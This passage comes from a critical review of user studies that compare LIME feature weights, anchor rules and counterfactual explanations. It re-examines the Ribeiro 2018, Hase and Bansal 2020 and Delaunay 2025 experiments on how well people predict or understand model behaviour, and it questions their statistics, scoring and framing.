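| Income, two explanations | 71% | 8% | 54% | 8% | Over 100 |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 54% | 1% | 24% | 1% | About 60 |
| Rearrest, two explanations | 46% | 17% | 43% | 2% | 0.2 |
| First photograph | 41% | 30% | 30% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Second photograph | 41% | 13% | 27% | Under 1% | 1.1 |

Students with LIME gave more right answers in all six comparisons. Students with anchors gave fewer wrong answers in four comparisons and almost the same number in the other two. Which explanation did better therefore depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

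The last column puts a number on this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. If R stands for the share of right answers and W for the share of wrong ones, the score is R − cW, and anchors overtake LIME when

c > (R for LIME − R for anchors) / (W for LIME − W for anchors).

For the income model with one explanation, this ratio is (60.9 − 43.1) / (28.3 − 0), or about 0.6. Anchors are therefore better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 0.6 times the benefit of a right one.

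In four of the comparisons, the penalty needed is between 0.2 and 1.1, so even a moderate penalty for wrong answers favors anchors. In the other two, no realistic penalty would be enough. Students with two LIME lists for the income model gave about 16 percentage points more right answers than students with anchors, and hardly any more wrong ones. With one explanation of the rearrest model, LIME led by 30 points. LIME's lead is clear in both rows, but the exact penalties mean little because they come from dividing by a tiny difference in wrong answers.

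Averaged over all six comparisons, students with LIME got about 52% of cases right and 16% wrong, while students with anchors got 37% right and 2% wrong. Anchors therefore score higher than LIME only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.1 times the credit for a right one. If the penalty equals the credit, the two score nearly the same.

Test designers often set the penalty for a wrong answer so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. With two possible answers, that penalty is 1, and the groups rank as they would if they had flipped a coin for every case they skipped. By this standard, anchors score higher on income with one explanation and on rearrest with two, and LIME scores higher in the other two comparisons on tabular data. The photographs had five possible answers, so the penalty is only 0.25, and LIME scores higher in both comparisons. People might do better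 than chance on the cases they skipped, so this doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had been required to answer. Hase and Bansal required everyone to answer in their 2020 study.

Ribeiro and colleagues write in the abstract of *Anchors* that anchors let users predict a model's behavior "with less effort and higher precision". The data support both claims on average, but they don't support the broader reading that people with anchors could correctly predict more of what the model would do. In their 2016 paper, the researchers had listed coverage, precision and effort as the three properties involved in whether people can predict a model. The 2018 abstract mentions only precision and effort, the two on which anchors did better.

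A defense of the rules would be that precision comes first. *Anchors* argues in its introduction that people hardly understand a model if they often think they know what it will do and are wrong. This is persuasive when a confident mistake does real damage, such as when a bank employee wrongly tells a regulator that the model never rejects a certain kind of applicant. Saying "I don't know" would do little harm there. The argument is less persuasive for a developer who wants a rough idea of how the model treats many different cases and can easily check any single prediction.

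Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), came closer to this view. It reports the same experiment and numbers but adds that LIME generally has higher coverage, and that the choice of explanation should depend on whether precision or coverage matters more in the setting. The thesis also recommends LIME outright for predictions near the decision boundary, whereas the conference paper said only that LIME may be better there.

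### Compared with no explanation

By the same multiplication, students with no explanation got about 44% of the income cases right and 36% wrong. With one anchor, they got 43% right and none wrong, the best result for anchors in the study. The model's behavior on income must have been hard to guess from ten examples, because the students' 54.8% precision without an explanation is barely better than a coin flip if the model's two predictions are about equally common.

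On the rearrest data, seeing one anchor reduced both wrong and right answers. Without an explanation, students were right on about 53% of cases and wrong on 11%. With an anchor, wrong answers nearly disappeared, but right answers fell to 24%. Students had been predicting this model fairly well from examples and common sense, and the rule seems to have made them give up many correct guesses. Under the scoring formula, the anchor was an improvement only if a wrong answer counted nearly three times as much as a right one. Someone who already has a decent sense of a model may therefore lose correct answers by relying strictly on one narrow rule.

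LIME's results varied by task. One list increased right answers and reduced wrong ones on both tabular datasets, especially rearrest, where wrong answers fell from 11% to 1%. On the photographs, it increased both. For the first photograph, right answers rose from 24% to 41% and wrong answers from 15% to 30%. With two lists for the rearrest model, students gave fewer right answers (46%) and more wrong ones (17%) than with no explanation. Their precision was 72.9%, against 83.1% without explanations. Ribeiro overlooks this result in the thesis, which states that precision was higher with LIME than without explanations everywhere except on the first photograph.

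The round without explanations always came first, so the students had more practice by the time they saw an explanation. This probably makes both methods look somewhat better than they are relative to the baseline, in both speed and accuracy. It affects the comparison between anchors and LIME much less, because both came after the same round without explanations.

### How much the study can establish

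Although 26 people took part, each figure for LIME or anchors comes from about half of them. The published coverage figures fit groups of 13. On the income data, for instance, 13 students with ten cases each had 130 cases in total. The 89.2% coverage with one LIME list is 116 of 130, and the 43.1% with one anchor is 56 of 130. The other coverage figures for LIME and anchors also correspond to whole numbers of answers.

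The perfect score with one income anchor thus means no mistakes in 56 predictions. If those predictions were independent, a true error rate of up to about 5% could plausibly produce that score by luck. The uncertainty is larger because each student made several predictions using the same explanation, so they weren't fully independent. On the rearrest data with one explanation, precision was 98.1% with LIME and 97.8% with anchors, and each figure reflects only about one wrong answer. The large gaps on the photographs, where each group had 260 questions, are harder to attribute to luck in the students' answers.

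Each result in the table depends on one or two explained predictions per student, so adding students would not have removed the uncertainty about the explanations. With a second LIME list, precision rose from 68.3% to 89.9% on income but fell from 98.1% to 72.9% on rearrest. These opposite changes are hard to explain unless the results depended heavily on which predictions the lists explained or which test cases came up. A different pair of explanations could well have changed the ranking in some rows.

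Anchors had a smaller drop of this kind. Precision with two income anchors was 87.4%, below the 95% the rules are supposed to guarantee. People who predicted only when a rule applied should have made about four mistakes in their 81 predictions, but the reported precision implies about ten. Some students may have made predictions when neither rule applied, once they had two, or several may have seen the same exception to a rule. Ribeiro and colleagues note that two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same case, but they consider this unlikely and don't say whether it happened in the experiment.

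The researchers were testing their own method, and several of their choices favored it. They told students to answer only when very confident, made precision the main measure, and didn't penalize groups for skipping cases. They had invented LIME too, so they weren't trying to discredit a competitor, and they published the coverage figures that allow a different reading. Still, the study appeared in the paper that introduced anchors to a wider audience, and a replication by people with no stake in either method would be stronger evidence.

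The students' training also limits the results. People who had studied machine learning would be more likely than most to abstain when a rule doesn't apply, and they may have been better at adding up weights. The perfect score with one income anchor shows that no student made a mistake by assuming the opposite prediction when a condition failed, but people without this background might.

Finally, the test cases were a random sample, so students could sometimes match the model just by giving the correct real-world answer. Hase and Bansal later blocked this shortcut by balancing cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. The shortcut may help explain why students did so well on the rearrest data before seeing any explanation. Someone with many earlier convictions is more likely to be rearrested, and a reasonably accurate model will usually predict that. Both groups could use the shortcut,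 but it would have helped most on cases that the explanation left undecided. Students with anchors had more of those cases, but the instruction to answer only when very confident discouraged them from using the shortcut.

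## The 2020 Hase and Bansal study: only feature weights on tabular data clearly helped

Students in the 2018 experiment could skip cases they were unsure about and could sometimes predict the model's output just by knowing the right answer. Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to prevent both. They tested LIME, anchors and three other kinds of explanation on film reviews and census records. For the census records, they copied the 2018 paper's data processing and neural network design, so this half of the study is a fairly direct check on the earlier income results. LIME clearly improved people's predictions on the census records. Anchors helped about half as much, and that gain could be due to chance. Neither made a noticeable difference on film reviews.

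### Four controls

Hase and Bansal say that no earlier study had combined their four design choices. One was to test people on different cases from the ones explained, so that an explanation couldn't reveal the answer. Three earlier studies had used the same cases for both.

The study also compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained. People learn something about a model from seeing a few of its predictions, so a test taken after studying explained examples measures the combined effect of the examples and explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues also began with a round without explanations, in which students saw ten predictions, but the students then saw one or two explained predictions instead of the same ten with explanations added.

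Hase and Bansal also chose test items so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Their income model was right about 83% of the time, so on a random sample, someone who always answered with each person's true income would score about 83%. On the balanced items, the same strategy scores 50%. Hase and Bansal balanced the model's outputs too, so giving the same answer every time also scores 50%.

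Finally, they required participants to answer every question (forced choice), so that explanations that apply to very few cases would not benefit from skipped questions. In a talk about the study, Hase and Bansal mention an alternative, which is to penalize people for skipping.

### The two tests, phase by phase

The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. People studied 16 cases, each with its true label and the model's prediction.
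2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, depending on how much time they had. They could not look back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with an explanation of each prediction.
4. They predicted the same test cases again, still without looking back and without explanations of those cases.

The study measured the change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions. Hase and Bansal write that only the explanations can account for an improvement. That is slightly too strong, because people also saw the examples and answered the questions a second time. A group that repeated the phases without explanations would have shown how much this practice helped. The practice probably helped little, since several groups hardly improved. It also can't easily explain a difference between LIME and anchors, because both groups had the same practice.

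The counterfactual simulation test had two rounds. In both, people saw 32 cases (or 16, if time was short), each with the true label, the model's prediction and an edited version, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original prediction. The explanation stayed on the screen, so this test relied much less on memory.

Software edited each census record by changing one to three features to random values, and each review by replacing up to five words with words that occur in similar contexts. It generated 10,000 edited copies of each case, then picked one at random either from those that kept the original prediction or from those that changed it, with a 50% chance of each.

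This balancing affects how people should use an anchor. Normally, an anchor gives no basis for predicting the model's output when a case fails one of the rule's conditions. But in this study, half of the edits changed the model's prediction, and few of those edits can have left a precise rule's conditions intact. An edit that broke a condition was therefore more likely than not to have changed the prediction, so it made sense to guess "changed". Hase and Bansal checked that people understood the balancing, but they don't report whether anyone used it this way.

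### People, models and methods

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students earned $15 an hour and worked in person, reading the material and entering answers in spreadsheets. Hase and Bansal excluded two students who failed a screening test on the explanation method and the procedure, and a third who finished implausibly fast. Ten of the remaining 29 came back for a second test with different data and a different explanation, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses (1,103 forward and 1,063 counterfactual).

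Those 39 tests covered ten conditions, one for each pairing of five explanation methods with two datasets. Hase and Bansal assigned people to conditions at random until each condition had at least three full tests, then gave the remaining people the Composite method described below. Most conditions therefore had only three or four people. On census records, LIME had 179 responses and anchors had 215. A full test had at most 64 questions, so at least three people must have seen LIME and at least four must have seen anchors.

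The text data were 10,662 excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network labeled positive or negative with 81% accuracy. The tabular data were records of 15,682 people, and a smaller network predicted whether each earned more than $50,000 a year.

Besides LIME and anchors, the study tested three methods that Hase and Bansal developed or adapted. The Prototype method uses a different model, which classifies a case by its similarity to stored examples. It shows people the most similar example and the features that mattered most for the match. The Decision Boundary method shows a short series of edits that would reverse the model's prediction. The Composite method combines the other four methods' explanations into one.

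### What changed after the explanations

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Each dataset column combines both tests, and each test column combines both datasets.

| | Tabular data | Text | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.74% | 62.67% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
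| Anchors | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +1.68 ± 10.07 | +3.68 ± 9.67 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −1.93 ± 13.25 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +0.33 ± 10.30 | +3.80 ± 11.09 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

On tabular data, LIME raised accuracy from about 71% to 82% (p = .014), or between three and four more correct answers out of 32. The effect of anchors (p = .234) could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3.6 percentage points to a gain of 13.6, and the top of that range is higher than LIME's estimated gain.

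On text, LIME and anchors each improved people's accuracy by less than two points. With the best method, Composite, people reached only 66.5%, when guessing scores 50%. Hase and Bansal suggest in their talk that individual words, which both LIME and anchors used as features, are probably the wrong unit for explaining this kind of model.

One review shows how weights could still help. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the rating stayed positive after an edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few other changes. LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as positive evidence, and the edit kept both. LIME's main negative word was "sucks", whose replacement means something similar. Three of six answers from people in the LIME and Prototype groups were right before the explanations, and five of six were right afterward. No method improved accuracy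 on the "bittersweet" review described earlier.

LIME helped about equally in the two tests, while almost all of the gain from anchors came from the counterfactual test. The two anchor figures differ by only 4.8 points, and each is uncertain by 8 points or more, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a plausible reason is that people in the counterfactual test could check the rule against the edited case in front of them, while in the forward test they had to remember up to 16 rules and recognize when one applied. Remembering two or three rules would not have helped much, because in the 2018 simulations the average anchor for a neural network trained on this kind of income data covered only 7.6% of cases.

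Hase and Bansal say LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on tabular data, but they don't report the gain for each test separately. The 11.25-point gain is an average over the two tests, and most of it may have come from one of them.

The Prototype method's gain on the counterfactual test was the only other significant result (p = .032). Making this many comparisons raises the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck. If no explanation had any effect, and the ten pairings of method and dataset were independent, the chance that at least one would reach LIME's p = .014 is 1 − (1 − .014)¹⁰, or about 13%. That is too low to dismiss LIME's result, but it makes the evidence weaker than the p-value suggests.

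The Composite result is another reason for caution. People in that group saw LIME's weights along with the other explanations, but they improved by only 0.33 points on tabular data. The other explanations may have distracted them, much as six additional weights seem to have confused people in the apartment experiments, or LIME's true benefit may be smaller than 11 points.

### LIME's lead over anchors

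Hase and Bansal compared each method only with its own baseline and never tested LIME against anchors, so their results don't show that weights work better than rules. LIME's gain on tabular data is statistically significant and the anchors' gain is not, but the difference between two such gains can still be well within the range of chance. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes treating such a contrast as evidence of a real difference as a common mistake.

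The published intervals allow a rough test. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the standard error is 8.83 / 1.96 = 4.5 points for LIME and 8.58 / 1.96 = 4.4 for anchors. If the two groups are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(4.5² + 4.4²) ≈ 6.3.

The difference is 11.25 − 5.01 = 6.24 points, or two questions in 32, which is about one standard error. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about a third of the time (p ≈ .32).

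*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a later post on the same blog, has a very similar example. Two identical experiments give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most readers would take to mean no effect and a strong effect. By the same arithmetic, the two estimates differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

The same calculation for all four columns of the results gives:

| | LIME's gain minus anchors' gain | 95% interval |
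|---|---|---|
| Tabular data | +6.2 | −6.1 to +18.6 |
| Text | −0.7 | −14.2 to +12.7 |
| Forward test | +4.8 | −9.0 to +18.7 |
| Counterfactual test | −0.4 | −13.6 to +12.8 |

Every interval includes zero, so the study doesn't show that weights are better than rules or that the two are equally good. On tabular data, the results are compatible with anything from anchors being 6 points better to LIME being almost 19 points better.

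This calculation assumes the two gains are independent, which is not quite right, because everyone who worked on the census data answered the same questions. If some questions were easier to improve on with any explanation, luck in the choice of questions would have moved both gains in the same direction, and the gap between them would be more certain than the calculation implies. But the gains would need a correlation of about 0.74 for the gap to be significant. That seems unlikely, because nobody was in both groups and much of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

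The published intervals are probably also too narrow. Hase and Bansal calculated them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples from the study's participants and questions and measures how much the result varies. With only three or four people in a group, a bootstrap tends to underestimate how much people differ. Their bootstrap also kept the same 16 learning examples throughout, so the intervals don't account for the chance that a different set of examples would have favored another method.

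Hase and Bansal estimated each group's starting score with a statistical model that pulls the group's accuracy before the explanations toward the average of all groups, which adds some further uncertainty. This avoids crediting the explanation when a group merely recovers from an unlucky start. But if a group started above average because its members were good at the task, the adjustment would count some of their skill as a gain. Hase and Bansal report that the groups with the largest gains had started above average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it.

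LIME also led on tabular data in the 2018 experiment, where students using it got more of all the income cases right than students using anchors. The 2020 study required an answer for every case, so people with anchors could no longer make up for this by abstaining when no rule applied.

### What people thought of the explanations

People rated each explanation they saw from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Hase and Bansal told them to judge whether the explanation gave the reasons for the prediction, even if the prediction was wrong.

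| | Tabular data | Text |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 ± 0.63 | 4.78 ± 1.47 |
| Anchors | 4.99 ± 0.71 | 3.86 ± 0.59 |
| Prototype | 4.20 ± 0.82 | 4.45 ± 1.02 |
| Decision Boundary | 4.61 ± 1.14 | 3.85 ± 0.60 |
| Composite | 5.10 ± 1.04 | 4.47 ± 0.58 |

LIME has the highest average rating on both datasets, whereas most of the students in 2018 preferred anchors. These results don't conflict much, because the differences between LIME and anchors are again within the range of chance, and different people rated the two methods on each dataset. The 2018 students had used both methods and could compare them directly.

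People may also have rated explanations slightly higher when the model was right. On tabular data, the average rating was 5.09 for explanations of correct predictions and 4.64 for incorrect ones. Hase and Bansal report that this difference isn't significant, although it would be barely significant by the rough calculation used above for LIME and anchors.

People's ratings did not reliably predict whether an explanation would help. The Composite explanations had the second-highest rating on tabular data but the smallest gain in accuracy. Hase and Bansal also looked at individual answers in the counterfactual test, where people rated an explanation and then predicted the output for the edited case. They used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a right answer changed with the rating. Between ratings of 4 and 5, that chance differed by between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points on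 tabular data, and between −2.9 and +5.2 on text.

Those ranges include zero, but they also include relationships strong enough to be useful. At the upper end, accuracy would be roughly 15 points higher for an explanation rated 6 than for one rated 3. When Hase and Bansal adjusted the text ratings for how generously each person rated, the range widened to between −3.9 and +12.2 points for a rating one standard deviation above that person's average. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that ratings and accuracy are unrelated, but they warn researchers not to assume that a survey of users can replace a test of what those users can predict.

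### Memory, strange edits and the choice of examples

Some participants told Hase and Bansal that in the prediction phases they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples. Rules may have been harder to remember than weights. Someone who reads 16 LIME lists for census records will often see the same features, and can form a general impression that, say, being married pushes the prediction up and having little education pushes it down. It is harder to form such an impression from rules with different combinations of conditions. If so, anchors would do better in a forward test where people could keep looking at the examples, which is probably closer to how an analyst would use them, but Hase and Bansal didn't test this.

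Hase and Bansal also concede that many of the edited reviews don't read like anything a reviewer would write. One contained the phrase "vibrant with devoid events". The census edits could be just as odd, since the software chose new values at random without checking that they were plausible together. Hase and Bansal defend including such cases because the model will still produce an output for each one, and they wanted to cover all of its possible behavior. That is reasonable for someone testing a model for faults, but less relevant to a loan officer, who will mostly see ordinary applicants.

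How researchers generate the edits can change how much an explanation appears to help. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used a similar before-and-after test for the explanations that language models give of their own answers to yes-or-no questions. The measured benefit depended strongly on how they edited the questions. When an edit added helpful facts, for example, the stronger of two AI judges predicted the answer fairly well without any explanation, which left less room for an explanation to help.

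The most important caveat for anchors is how the learning examples were chosen. Hase and Bansal didn't use the 2018 procedure for picking explanations that together cover many cases, because it doesn't work for the Prototype and Decision Boundary methods and they doubted its value for text. They say both LIME and anchors might do better on forward simulation with well-chosen examples. The 2018 simulations suggest anchors would benefit more.

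Hase and Bansal also gave every group the same number of examples and let people read at their own pace. They point out that a study could instead give every group the same reading time. If anchors are quicker to read, as the 2018 timings suggest, people could study more of them in that time.

### Reuse of the design and the results

Hase and Bansal released their code, test items and statistical analysis script, so other researchers could repeat the experiment with new participants, but nobody appears to have published a replication. Later work has mostly reused the study's design or published averages, with software in place of human participants.

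In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to do the participants' task, which was to predict the income model's output from a census record and an explanation. They compared the network's accuracy with the published human averages on tabular data.

| Explanation | Program trained on 16 cases | Program trained on 1,000 cases | People |
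|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, as people saw it | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| LIME, weights only | 86.3% | 96.3% | Not tested |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The program did better with LIME than with anchors, and Chen and colleagues conclude that this supports the human result. The support is weaker than it looks because the program saw an explanation of the same case it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal deliberately avoided in their forward test. The full LIME explanation includes the linear formula's prediction for that case, so near-perfect scores are unsurprising.

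When Chen and colleagues gave the program only LIME's weights, its average accuracy was slightly lower than with anchors after training on 16, 32 or 100 cases, and higher only after 1,000, which is more than any participant in a user study will see. Much of LIME's advantage in this simulation therefore came from the prediction printed beneath the weights. Chen and colleagues also label the human scores "forward simulation", although those scores combine the forward and counterfactual tests. They do note in an appendix that the original p-values compare each method only with having no explanation.

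Language models can take the participants' place without any special training. *ConSim* (2025) proposed using them to compare explanations at a scale that would be too expensive with people, as a way to approximate human studies, not replace them. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, extended that work to LIME and other methods on text. In their test, which is much like the forward test, a language model receives some of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicts the classifier's output for new texts without explanations. The classifier is wrong on half of those new texts. Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the four language models and worsened those of the fourth.

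Their results also show a weakness in balancing. On several datasets, a language model that knew only the task and the names of the categories matched the classifier more than 70% of the time. Always giving the correct label would match it only 50% of the time, so the language model must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes as the classifier. Some texts mislead different readers in the same way. Poché and colleagues propose that language models mostly solve the original task themselves and change few answers because of an explanation.

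The same thing may have happened with people in 2020. Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted the model's output on 71% of the tabular items before they saw any explanation. They may have learned that much from 16 examples, or they may have shared some of the model's assumptions about who earns a high income. Asking them to predict before they saw any examples would have distinguished between these two possibilities.

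## The 2025 Delaunay study: rules made it easiest to name the features that mattered

The 2018 and 2020 experiments each tested about thirty students, nearly all with some training in computing or statistics. In the doctoral thesis *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2023) objected that such people already know the concepts involved, and ran the comparison with 280 members of the public. Delaunay, Galárraga, Largouët and van Berkel published the study in 2025. It compared anchors, LIME weights and counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to the input that would have altered the model's prediction.

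People shown anchors were best at picking out the features in the explanation. But participants never had to predict the model's output on a new input, so the study tests the earlier step of taking in what an explanation contains.

### Three explanations in a common format

The researchers trained two neural networks. The first used 15 facts about people's habits and background to sort them into four categories from "underweight" to "obese", and was right 78% of the time. They left out body mass index because including it would have made the task too easy. The second network used eight facts about American defendants to sort them into four levels of risk of reoffending, and was right 67% of the time.

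Software usually shows feature weights as bars and rules and counterfactuals as sentences, so comparing the usual displays would mix the effect of an explanation's content with the effect of its layout. To separate the two, the researchers made a chart version and a bulleted text version of each type of explanation.

The chart of weights had one bar per feature. The bar's length showed the size of the weight, and its direction showed which way the feature pushed the prediction. Small weights were combined into a single bar labeled "Other features", starting with the first feature whose weight was less than half the size of the one before it. With weights of 20, 15, 12, 5 and 4, for instance, the last two would share a bar.

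The chart for a rule had one bar per condition. In the thesis's example, the model predicts "obese" for 50% of people with a family history of obesity. Adding the condition of being aged 23 to 26 raises this to 71%, and adding that they do no physical activity raises it to 90%. The bars in the counterfactual chart showed how far each change would move the prediction toward another category.

An ordinary anchor has no such percentages for its separate conditions, so this version also gives the reader something like weights. But the bars are easy to misread, because the model predicts "obese" for some share of people in general, and that share is included in the first 50% shown for family history. If it were 25%, family history would add only 25 points, not much more than the 21 for age or the 19 for inactivity. The bars would also change if the conditions came in a different order.

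The study used seven groups of 20 people for each dataset. Six groups each saw a different pairing of explanation and layout, and a control group saw the model's predictions without explanations. Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and had at least finished high school. The researchers replaced anyone who failed a question about the task.

Each participant judged four people, one from each of the model's categories. For each person, they first made their own prediction and rated their confidence in it. Then they saw the model's prediction, with an explanation unless they were in the control group, and ticked the features they thought the model had used. They could then change their prediction, and they rated their confidence again and how well they understood the model. After the fourth case, they filled in questionnaires on trust, understanding and satisfaction.

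### How the ticks became a score

The researchers compared the ticked features with the features in the explanation:

feature precision = features both ticked and in the explanation / features ticked

feature recall = features both ticked and in the explanation / features in the explanation

Feature precision is unrelated to rule precision and human precision, which are both about the model's predictions. Delaunay illustrates the scoring with simplified answers from "User J", who was given rules for the obesity model.

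| Case | Features ticked | Features in the rule | In both | Feature precision | Feature recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Same as the rule | Same as the ticks | All | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

User J's average precision is 0.83 and average recall is 0.63. The thesis gives a precision of 1/3 for the fourth case, probably by mistake. J ticked one feature and it was in the rule, so by the definition the precision should be 1.

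### Rules had the highest precision

On obesity, median feature precision was about 0.9 with rules, above 0.5 with weights and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which did no better than the control group. On recidivism, the type of explanation also made a clear difference, and the median with weights was again above 0.5, but Delaunay describes the effects of explanations as weaker than on obesity.

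| Measure | Obesity | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Feature precision | Differed by explanation (p < .001) | Differed by explanation (p < .001) |
| Feature recall | Differed by explanation (p < .001) and by its pairing with a layout (p < .01) | No significant difference |
| Understanding, rated during each case | Differed by explanation (p < .05) | No significant difference |
| Understanding, final questionnaire | No significant difference | No significant difference |
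| Change in confidence | Differed by layout (p < .01) | No significant difference |
| Trust, final questionnaire | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Switching to the model's prediction | Differed by pairing of explanation and layout (p < .05) | No significant difference |

The researchers ran 54 tests of the explanation, the layout or the combination of the two, including tests on time and satisfaction, which are not in the table. About three would fall below .05 by chance alone, and seven did. The precision results are too strong to dismiss as chance, but the results near .05, on rated understanding and on switching, could easily be flukes.

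The study also tested only whether the explanations differed at all, not whether rules beat weights. The gap on obesity looks large enough to be real for the cases people saw. But all participants given the same dataset judged the same four people, so the result compares only four rules with four lists of weights. This is much the same limit as in 2018.

People shown weights made a surprising number of errors. A median not far above 0.5 would mean that many of the features they ticked weren't in the explanation they had just read. Delaunay suggests that some participants distrusted the explanation and ticked what they thought was important, while others expected the model to be more complicated than the explanation implied. Preconceptions could also explain why the type of explanation mattered more for obesity, since most people have ideas about what causes weight gain and few know much about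 reoffending.

Delaunay suspects that rules did well because they resemble the reasoning people learn at school and because it is clear when they apply. The second reason doesn't fit this task, because each explanation was about the person on the screen and so clearly applied.

### Text, charts and trust

For the obesity model, people shown rules or weights recalled more of the listed features from text than from charts, while people shown counterfactuals recalled more from charts. Delaunay recommends charts for weights and text for counterfactuals, the opposite of what recall alone would suggest.

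On the obesity task, charts raised people's confidence in their own final predictions. Delaunay treats this as a sign of trust in the model and suspects that a complicated-looking chart makes people think more work went into it. But people can become more confident in their predictions for other reasons. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), a study of a tool that estimates cancer risk, found that participants trusted text more than charts and felt they understood it better, although it found no evidence of a difference in how well they actually understood. The two studies disagree about trust, so they don't support a general rule about layout.

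The researchers also counted how often people who had disagreed with the model switched to its prediction. For the obesity model, people with counterfactuals or no explanation tended to switch more than people with rules or weights. People shown rules as text had better recall but switched less than people shown rules as charts. Delaunay sees a similar pattern in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), where people understood rules better than examples but trusted them less. Switching less isn't necessarily worse, because the obesity model was wrong about one person in five. The thesis doesn't report whether people who switched became more accurate, which would be more informative.

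Rises in people's confidence correlated moderately with switching, at 0.43 on recidivism and 0.49 on obesity. How well people felt they understood the model did not correlate with feature precision or recall, either in the ratings during the task or in the final questionnaire. On obesity, the top quarter of these ratings began at about 4.7 out of 5 with rules, 4.2 with weights or counterfactuals, and 4 with no explanation. Some people in the control group didn't seem to notice that they had received no explanation.

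### Reading an explanation back

The researchers scored the features participants ticked by comparing them with the explanation, not with the model's behavior. A participant could therefore get a perfect score by copying the features from the explanation, even if the explanation was wrong about the model.

The score also doesn't measure most of what a person needs to predict the model's behavior. In the earlier lending example, the anchor was "no past default and income above $48,000". Someone who ticked "past default" and "income" would get full marks even if they forgot the $48,000 threshold or thought a higher income counted against an applicant. For weights, the score doesn't measure whether people know their signs or sizes.

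A person who can't pick out the features in an explanation is unlikely to apply it well, so the low scores with weights are a reason for caution about using LIME with the public. They don't establish Delaunay's conclusion that rules are the most effective way to explain a model's inner workings. One participant with weights wrote of not understanding "why the AI kept selecting different criteria to assess each individual". That person had noticed that the explanations varied but not that each one was local. This misunderstanding could cause serious errors on new cases, and a feature-naming score can't detect it.

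The marking also doesn't match the question. People ticked the features they thought the model had used, but a neural network can use all 15, including many that an explanation leaves out. A counterfactual such as "with no family history and different exercise habits, the prediction would have been 'overweight'" gives no reason to think that diet played no part, so someone who also ticked diet could be right about the model and still lose marks. An anchor comes closer to justifying the assumption that no other feature matters, so the marking suits rules better than counterfactuals.

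Rules may also have benefited from being short. In one obesity example, the weights highlighted five features, the rule had three and the counterfactual had two. The effect of length on the scores can be calculated for three hypothetical participants: one who ticks at random from the 15 features, one who copies the whole explanation but adds two features that aren't in it, and one who ticks only two of the listed features.

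| Explanation | Precision, random ticks | Precision, copies all and adds two | Recall, ticks only two listed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (five features) | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Rule (three features) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual (two features) | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A short explanation makes high recall easier but high precision harder, because each extra tick is a larger share of the total. If this example is typical, short explanations lowered the precision scores for rules, which still beat weights, and account for part of the counterfactuals' low score. Shortness could also have helped rules indirectly, since people have less to read and may be less tempted to add features when they can see where the list ends. The thesis doesn't report the average length of the explanations, so we can't tell how much length mattered.

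Delaunay acknowledges that asking people to reproduce the model's behavior on other examples could measure a deeper understanding, but would take participants more effort. In the thesis defense slides, Delaunay proposes matching the task to the explanation: naming important features for rules, generalizing to similar cases for weights, and answering what-if questions for counterfactuals. By that standard, the 2025 study tested all three on the task best suited to rules. LIME ranked above anchors in a 2026 survey that used a different comprehension test. Giving each type of explanation its own task would be fairer, but the scores would no longer be comparable. Forward simulation is close to the task proposed for weights, and it can be used to test anchors too.

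## The 2026 Kaufman study: LIME scored highest on comprehension and Anchors lowest

Delaunay's feature-naming test favored rules, but Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) asked different questions and got the opposite result in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (published online in December 2025 and in a journal's January 2026 issue). Of the six displays they tested, LIME's scored highest on comprehension and the anchor display scored lowest. However, two of their three questions were about the size and direction of each feature's effect, which a list of weights shows and a rule doesn't. The questions were also about the applicant on the screen, so participants didn't have to predict what the model would do with a new applicant.

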